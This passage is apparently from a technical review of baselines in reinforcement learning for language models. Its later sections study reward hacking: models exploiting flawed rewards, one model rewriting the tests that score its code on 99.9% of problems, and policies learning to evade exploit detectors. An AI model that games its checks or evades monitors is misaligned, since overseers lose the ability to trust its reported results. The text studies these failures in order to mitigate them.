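where $\bar r_\mu$ is the older policy's mean reward. The first term stays constant until the older policy is replaced. If the baseline is below $\bar r_\mu$, the second term pulls down an answer more strongly as it becomes more probable, so training settles on a mixture of answers. At $b = \bar r_\mu$ this pull vanishes. Every logit then moves at a constant speed, and the answer with the largest $\mu(y)(r(y)-b)$ takes all the probability, whether or not it is the best. Above $\bar r_\mu$ the second term reinforces whatever is already probable, and the result depends on where the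 policy started.

Below $\bar r_\mu$, the final policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\max\big(\mu(y)(r(y)-b) - \tau,\; 0\big)}{\bar r_\mu - b},$$

where $\tau$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose an older policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so its mean reward is 0.52. The formula gives these final policies:

| Baseline | A | B | C | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
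| −1 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 to 0.52 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

All of these policies beat the older policy's 0.52, but a baseline of 0.4 or more eliminates A, the best answer. If the new policy then generates the next round of data, A never comes back. With a lower baseline, repeated rounds eventually favour A, although a very low baseline slows this down. A overtakes B after 5 rounds with a baseline of 0.3, 6 with 0 and 12 with −1. Arnal and colleagues prove in general that no round lowers the expected reward if the baseline is below the older policy's mean reward, and that repeated rounds reach the best answer only if the baseline is low enough.

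With a baseline of 0, each answer's final probability is proportional to its old probability times its reward. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, use this to analyse REINFORCE with infrequent sampling. Each stage of training moves towards a fixed, reward-weighted version of the policy that generated that stage's data.

### Lower baselines in language-model training

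Arnal and colleagues then trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Each model learned from groups of 8 answers generated by an older copy of itself, which was updated only every 250 training steps. Right answers received a reward of 1 and wrong answers −1, and the baseline was the group's mean reward plus an adjustable offset.

Accuracy improved as the offset rose towards 0 from below, but training collapsed at 0 or higher. All seven Llama 8B runs with an offset of 0 collapsed, while all seven with an offset of −0.1 stayed stable. The point of collapse closely matches the threshold in the theory. Arnal and colleagues also found that the lower baseline learned faster than GRPO and reached higher accuracy in this setting, though they say this needs further testing. The training data was up to 250 steps old, which is unusually demanding, and training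 with fresher samples may not need the offset.

In the earlier group with one right answer in four, lowering the group mean by 0.1 raises the right answer's advantage from 0.75 to 0.85 and shrinks each wrong answer's from −0.25 to −0.15. Arnal and colleagues argue that a model has less to learn from another policy's mistakes, which it might not make anyway. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* also treats good and bad examples from older data differently, but through the importance weights. Some methods raise the baseline instead. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes CoRPO, which uses a minimum acceptable reward as the baseline whenever the group mean falls below it, so that training never reinforces a failed answer.

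*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) interprets the lower baseline as ordinary REINFORCE plus a penalty for moving away from the older model's answers. *ASymPO* (2026) identifies a related source of instability when generation and training run at the same time. The advantages in a group still sum to zero, but the current model may assign very different probabilities to the good and bad answers, so their contributions to the training loss no longer balance.

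Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask when the best policy is at least a resting point of training on older data, so that the expected update there is zero. They prove that this requires either importance weights for whole answers or a KL penalty with a suitable baseline. The penalty works because of a special property of the policy that maximises reward minus penalty. For that policy, every answer has the *same* penalised reward:

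$$R(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \text{constant},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The group mean equals this constant whoever wrote the answers, so every advantage is zero and training can stop there. A different baseline would leave a constant advantage on all the answers and push the policy away from its optimum.

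Cao and colleagues nevertheless find a use for a slightly lower baseline. It adds imitation, which keeps the model close to answers it has data for, where its reward estimates are more reliable. Their guarantee for the plain group mean requires data that cover everything any candidate policy might do, whereas with the lower baseline, the trained policy is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy the data cover well. The offset in their proof shrinks as the data grow, so it distorts the final policy less. The argument about resting points assumes that an action fully determines the next state, which is true when a model writes text but often false when it uses tools.

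### Subtracting the value of the action taken

*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (Turner and Einhorn, 2023) proposes deliberately changing the policy that learning ends at. Mode collapse means that a policy puts nearly all its probability on one or a few answers. In the paper's example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. Each update adds the advantage to the logit of the completion that the model chose and sets the value estimate to the latest reward.

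With even odds and a value estimate of 0, choosing "wedding" gives an advantage of 1 and raises its probability to 73%. The value estimate is now 1, so choosing "party" next gives an advantage of −0.5, which raises the probability of "wedding" to 82%. The estimate then drops to 0.5, so choosing "wedding" again gives an advantage of 0.5 and raises its probability to 88%. The same reward can keep reinforcing "wedding" without limit.

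Their alternative, *action-conditioned TD error* (ACTDE), subtracts the predicted value $q(a)$ of the action the model took. The first "wedding" gets an advantage of 1 and the first "party" gets 0.5. Both predictions are then correct, so all later updates are zero and "wedding" stays at 62%.

The general endpoint is easy to derive. Let $\eta$ be the policy's learning rate and $\alpha$ the learning rate for the predictions. Each time the model takes action $a$, its logit changes by $\eta(r(a) - q(a))$ and its prediction changes by $\alpha(r(a) - q(a))$. The logit's total change is therefore always $\eta/\alpha$ times the prediction's. If the predictions start at zero and training tries every action often enough, the final policy is

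$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{(\eta/\alpha)\,r(a)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. With equal learning rates, even starting odds and rewards of 10 and 11, this is a softmax over the rewards, with probabilities of 27% and 73%. In the three-answer example, the policy would go from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to about 0.29, 0.54 and 0.16, so B would remain the most common answer.

The predicted value of the chosen action is not a valid baseline, because it depends on that action. If the predictions were exact from the start, the expected update would be zero for every policy. All the learning comes from errors in the predictions, so where it ends depends heavily on the learning rates. If the predictions learn ten times more slowly than the policy, the 27% and 73% become about 0.005% and 99.995%. Maximising expected reward with a KL penalty of strength $\alpha/\eta$ towards the starting policy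 would give the same endpoint. The penalty makes the trade-off between reward and staying close to the starting policy explicit, and its optimum doesn't depend on the initial predictions.

Einhorn tested ACTDE on a small transformer playing a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Two cooperations in a row earned 0.5 and two defections −0.74. Defecting after cooperating earned 2, and cooperating after defecting earned −1.76. With later rewards discounted by half at each step, the best strategy was to alternate. PPO learned this immediately. ACTDE did not settle on a single strategy, and its ten runs gave inconsistent results. They usually began by alternating, then drifted slowly towards either a softmax over returns or random choice. Turner and Einhorn think random choice is more likely, which would mean that longer training was erasing what the model had learned.

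One commenter on the post objected that the value estimate swung because its learning rate was 1, not because of how the advantage was defined, and that the swings did not cause mode collapse. Turner replied that ACTDE converges even with a constant learning rate. That is true, but the commenter is right about the cause. With an exact value function, "wedding" still has a positive advantage until its probability reaches 1, so its logit grows without limit, only more slowly. The policy ends on "wedding" because that word has the higher reward, so always choosing it maximises expected reward.

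Other commenters pointed out that designers often want the model to end up always choosing the highest-reward action. If a checking program gives right answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers a reward of 0, ACTDE with equal learning rates and even starting odds of a right or wrong answer would leave the model giving wrong answers 27% of the time.

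## Baselines when the reward is wrong

A policy that always chooses the highest-reward action is only as good as the reward. A reward model may score confident answers above correct ones, and a program may pass a test without doing anything useful. Training can then produce *reward hacking*, in which a policy gets high reward through behaviour the reward's designers did not want.

Three groups of four answers show what a group mean baseline does when the reward is wrong. An exploit here is a worthless answer that receives a reward of 1.

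| Group | Rewards | Mean | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four bad answers | −1, −1, −1, −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.3 |
| Three honest answers and an exploit | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 1 | 0.7 | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.3 |
| Four exploits | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The first two groups get identical advantages because their rewards differ only by a constant 1.6. Relative scoring doesn't measure whether an answer is acceptable, so the least bad answer is reinforced as strongly as the exploit. Using a fixed pass mark of 0 as the baseline would not change the direction of the expected update. A designer who wants a minimum standard can instead let the policy decline to answer for a reward of 0, which is higher than the reward for any of the four bad answers.

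In the third group, training neither strengthens nor removes the exploit. An occasional honest answer doesn't help. If the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.6, the mean is 0.9, so the honest answer gets an advantage of −0.3 and each exploit gets 0.1.

### Whether the baseline is at fault

The honest answers in the second group get negative advantages only because the exploit raised the mean. A baseline of 0.5 would have given each of them an advantage of 0.1, but a different baseline would not help on average. Suppose the policy gives the exploit 25% of the time and an honest answer with reward 0.6 otherwise, with one logit for each. The table shows how the exploit's logit changes.

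| Baseline | After an exploit | After an honest answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | −0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.7 | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 2 | −0.75 | 0.35 | 0.075 |

The average is 0.25 × 0.75 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.075, which depends on the gap between the two rewards but not on the baseline. If the exploit received the correct reward of 0, the same formula would give −0.1125, so the error comes from the reward.

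In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) ran a small simulation in which a policy chose among eight actions. Two of the actions were exploits, with the highest measured rewards but below-average true rewards. Training followed the exact expected gradient, so there was no sampling noise, and the policy still converged on the exploits.

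In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction following and health questions, using another model as the judge. In some runs, they kept the training algorithm the same but added 0.5 to the reward for answers with a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of task and feature. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus and 42.8 before training.

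Exploitation never took hold in the other two combinations, probably because the features were too rare. This is consistent with the formula above, which gives an average change of 0.0004 in the exploit's logit if the policy produces the exploit only 0.1% of the time.

The baseline can still make individual updates worse. If three honest answers get rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and an exploit gets 1, the best honest answer has an advantage of 0. Without the exploit, its advantage would be 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation adds to the problem, since an exploit that scores above three equally rewarded answers gets an advantage of 1.73 however small its lead. A low baseline can also make the policy commit to an exploit that it happens to sample early. These effects can change how soon an exploit takes over and, in an unlucky run, whether it takes over at all.

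### Discounting scores that a second judge does not support

To change the expected update, an algorithm needs some information about which rewards are wrong. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets this information by scoring each answer twice. If the training score is much higher than the second score, the answer gets a reliability weight below 1. In the paper's medical experiment, where scores ran from 0 to 1, an answer kept its full weight until the training score exceeded the second score by about 0.16. A difference of 0.3 reduced the weight to 0.07.

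The weight must also affect the baseline. Suppose a second score fully detects the exploit in the earlier example, so the exploit's weight is 0.

| Treatment of the exploit | Average change in its logit |
|---|---|
| None | 0.075 |
| Weight of 0, but still counted in the baseline | 0.019 |
| Weight of 0, and left out of the baseline | 0 |
| Reward corrected to 0 | −0.113 |

In the second row, the exploit gets no direct update, but it still counts toward the baseline, which stays at 0.7. Honest answers score below that, so they lose probability to the exploit. The usual proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged does not apply here, because the weight depends on the sampled answer. Leaving the exploit out lowers the baseline to 0.6 and prevents this loss, but only correcting the reward makes the exploit less likely.

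STAR-GRPO works like the third row, but with partial weights. It computes a weighted, outlier-resistant average for each group, then multiplies each advantage by the answer's own weight and a factor that shrinks when the whole group is unreliable. Tian and colleagues prove a bound for a group of $K$ answers in which one suspicious answer has weight $\epsilon$ and the others have full weight and equal rewards. The suspicious answer's advantage is at most $\epsilon$ in size, and each of the others is at most $\epsilon/(K-1)$. In the group with one exploit, a weight of 0.1 limits these sizes to 0.1 and 0.033. Ordinary GRPO with the standard deviation gives each honest answer −0.58, even if the algorithm reduces the exploit's weight afterwards.

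If too few answers in a group are reliable, STAR-GRPO skips the group. This stops further reinforcement when every answer is an exploit, but it doesn't make the exploits less likely. The method also misses an exploit that inflates both scores equally.

In the medical experiment, GPT-4o-mini scored a Qwen3-4B model's answers against a list of criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also scored them without the list. A third judge that was not used in training, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the results.

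| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge's score | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Independent judge's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Criteria credited only by the training judge | 24.6% | 22.0% |

Both methods optimised the same reward, so this is evidence that better weighting of answers can reduce reward hacking. But STAR-GRPO also used a second judge. The experiment did not test ordinary GRPO with a reward combining both judges, so it is unclear whether the second judge is more useful in the weights or in the reward.

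### Discounting advantages with fragile signs

SignCert-PO, a method from Ono and colleagues, measures how easily a small change to the reward model would flip the sign of an answer's advantage, and it needs no second score.

The reward model represents each answer as a list of numbers, its features, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of them. Let $A_j$ be answer $j$'s advantage and $d_j$ the distance between its features and the group's mean features. Changing the weights by a vector of length $\epsilon$ can change $A_j$ by at most $\epsilon d_j$, so the smallest change that flips the sign has length

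$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{d_j}.$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage $A_j$ by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, which shrinks advantages with $\Delta_j$ above $\epsilon$ and reverses the sign of those with $\Delta_j$ below it. The designer chooses what share of each batch to reverse, and Ono and colleagues tried shares from 10% to 50%.

Suppose that in the second group, the exploit's features are 3 units from the mean and each honest answer's features are 1 unit from it in the opposite direction. Then every $\Delta_j$ is 0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the advantages shrink to 0.15 for the exploit and −0.05 for each honest answer. With $\epsilon = 0.15$, they become −0.15 and 0.05, so the update favours the honest answers instead.

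However, SignCert-PO can't single out an exploit that is the only answer above the group mean. Such an exploit's advantage is as large in magnitude as all the others combined, and its feature distance is at most the sum of theirs, so its $\Delta_j$ is never the smallest in the group. The exploit's advantage can shrink or reverse only if at least one honest answer's advantage does too.

Ono and colleagues tested SignCert-PO with a large "gold" reward model standing in for human preferences. They trained a smaller reward model on its judgements, trained the policy on the smaller model, and then used the gold model to compare the policy's answers with reference answers. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's answer. The GRPO version here does not divide by the standard deviation.

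| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

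The largest gap between SignCert-PO and GRPO, with Pythia 1B, mostly reflects GRPO's collapse late in training. GRPO's win rate peaked at 55.8%, not far below SignCert-PO's peak of 62.1%. SignCert-PO also needed a KL penalty, since both methods collapsed when the penalty was very weak. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings using the gold model, which a designer with only a flawed reward would not have.

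Their own analysis suggests that much of the gain has little to do with unusual features. The discount depended mainly on the size of the advantage, and a version that used only this size still reached 54.3% with Pythia 1B. Much of the gain may come from discounting or reversing the small advantages of near-average answers, where a reward model's errors are most likely to change the sign.

### Right answers reached by guessing

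Sometimes a reward is accurate about the answer but says nothing about how the model found it. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, study right answers that come from guessing. If a policy reasons its way to the right answer with probability $p_r$ and otherwise guesses with success rate $p_g$, its total success rate is

$$p_r + (1-p_r)\,p_g.$$

On a four-option question, a policy that reasons correctly 20% of the time and otherwise guesses is right 40% of the time, so half of its right answers are guesses. GRPO gives every right answer in a group the same advantage, however the policy reached it. Wang and colleagues call the part of the advantage that comes from guessing *spurious advantage*.

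When reasoning succeeds more often than guessing, guessing has a negative advantage on average, so lucky guesses only add noise. But if guesses were right 25% of the time and reasoning only 15%, training would favour guessing with any baseline, because guessing would earn more reward on average.

Wang and colleagues argue that the problem extends to open-ended mathematics. They count 56% of the roughly 7,400 problems in a standard training set as guessable, but a problem meets their threshold if a random answer of the right form has only a 0.5% chance of being correct. Their figures imply an average chance of about 1.5% over the whole set. A related problem in multi-turn search tasks is that an agent that reaches the right answer after several pointless searches gets as much credit as one that searches efficiently.

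The proposed remedy, SignBalance, gives each right answer an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer the negative of the ratio of right to wrong answers in its group. With one right answer out of 16, the advantages are 1 and −0.07, each about a quarter of its value under GRPO. SignBalance scales all of a group's GRPO advantages by the same factor, so a correct guess still gets as much credit as a correct answer reached by reasoning.

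The weight of each prompt changes. In very large groups, the expected update is $\nabla_\theta p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate, so SignBalance maximises the average of $-\log(1-p)$.

| Success rate on the prompt | Weight per unit of success rate, GRPO | Weight per unit of success rate, SignBalance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 95% | 4.6 | 20 |

SignBalance thus shifts weight from hard prompts to easy ones. This may reduce the influence of lucky guesses, which may make up a larger share of the right answers on hard prompts. However, it changes the training objective and does not detect guesses.

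After training on the mathematics problems, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 36.6% on eight benchmarks with SignBalance and 34.2% with GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 43.8% with SignBalance and 42.8% with GRPO on a harder set. The smaller model gained most on multiple-choice tests, rising from 65.6% to 71.9% on SAT mathematics. All the scores on that test are multiples of 1/64, so the gain is probably four questions. On MATH-500, the smaller model scored 3 points lower with SignBalance than with GRPO. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the trained models guessed less.

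### Repairing the reward instead

Despite its name, the Advantage Modification method in *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) changes rewards before GRPO compares them. Wu and Tang trained models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests that scored their programs. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. To detect exploits, Wu and Tang found a direction in the model's activations that separated descriptions of taking shortcuts from descriptions of doing the work properly.

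If an answer's shortcut score is $z$ standard deviations above the group's average, the stronger version of the method multiplies its reward by $1 - 2/(1+e^{-z})$, which is negative for every positive $z$. At $z = 1$, a successful exploit receives a reward of −1.6 instead of 3.5, less than an honest attempt that compiles but fails the tests.

Phi-4-mini rewrote the tests on 99.9% of test problems after training without the penalty, compared with 24.9% after training with it. When the model could not change the tests, it solved 12.0% of problems after training with the penalty and 1.2% after training without it. Penalising exploits that another language model detected reduced the rate of test rewriting to 31.6%. Wu and Tang acknowledge that the simplest fix would be to stop the model from editing the tests.

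The first experiment in *STAR-GRPO* gives the most direct test of repairing the reward against repairing the comparison. The policy and the reward model used different vocabularies, and the faulty system passed the policy's token IDs to the reward model without translating them, so the reward model scored a different text from the one the policy had written. Under ordinary GRPO, this faulty score rose from −1.9 to 9.6 while answers grew to the maximum length.

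STAR-GRPO used the correctly translated text for the reward and the faulty score only to compute reliability. The correct score rose by 1.8. Ordinary GRPO with the same corrected reward raised it by 3.2, and its answers were about a fifth as long by the end. This shows that correcting the reward was enough to avoid the exploit, without changing the group mean. It does not show that reliability weights are harmful, because each method had only one run and the two averaged their losses over tokens differently.

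The evidence from SignCert-PO is more evenly balanced between retraining the reward model and discounting advantages. Periodic retraining, which kept the reward model accurate as the policy changed, raised GRPO's win rate with Pythia 1B from 21.0% to 57.6%. SignCert-PO reached 60.0% without retraining and 62.3% with it. Both results with retraining come from a single run, so the differences among 57.6%, 60.0% and 62.3% are too small to rank the methods. Discounting advantages is most useful when retraining is impossible, for instance because the designer has no more preference data.

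*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* warns that when a reward is corrected by penalising detected exploits, the policy may learn to evade the detector. In Wu and Tang's method, for example, an exploit with a below-average shortcut score keeps its full reward, so training can favour exploits that look less like shortcuts.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* adds a KL penalty on the model's predictions for the words of the prompt, without changing the reward or the baseline. The penalty discourages changes in how the model represents the task but leaves the policy free to change its answers. Across three tasks, it kept the exploit rate below 3%, while ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%.
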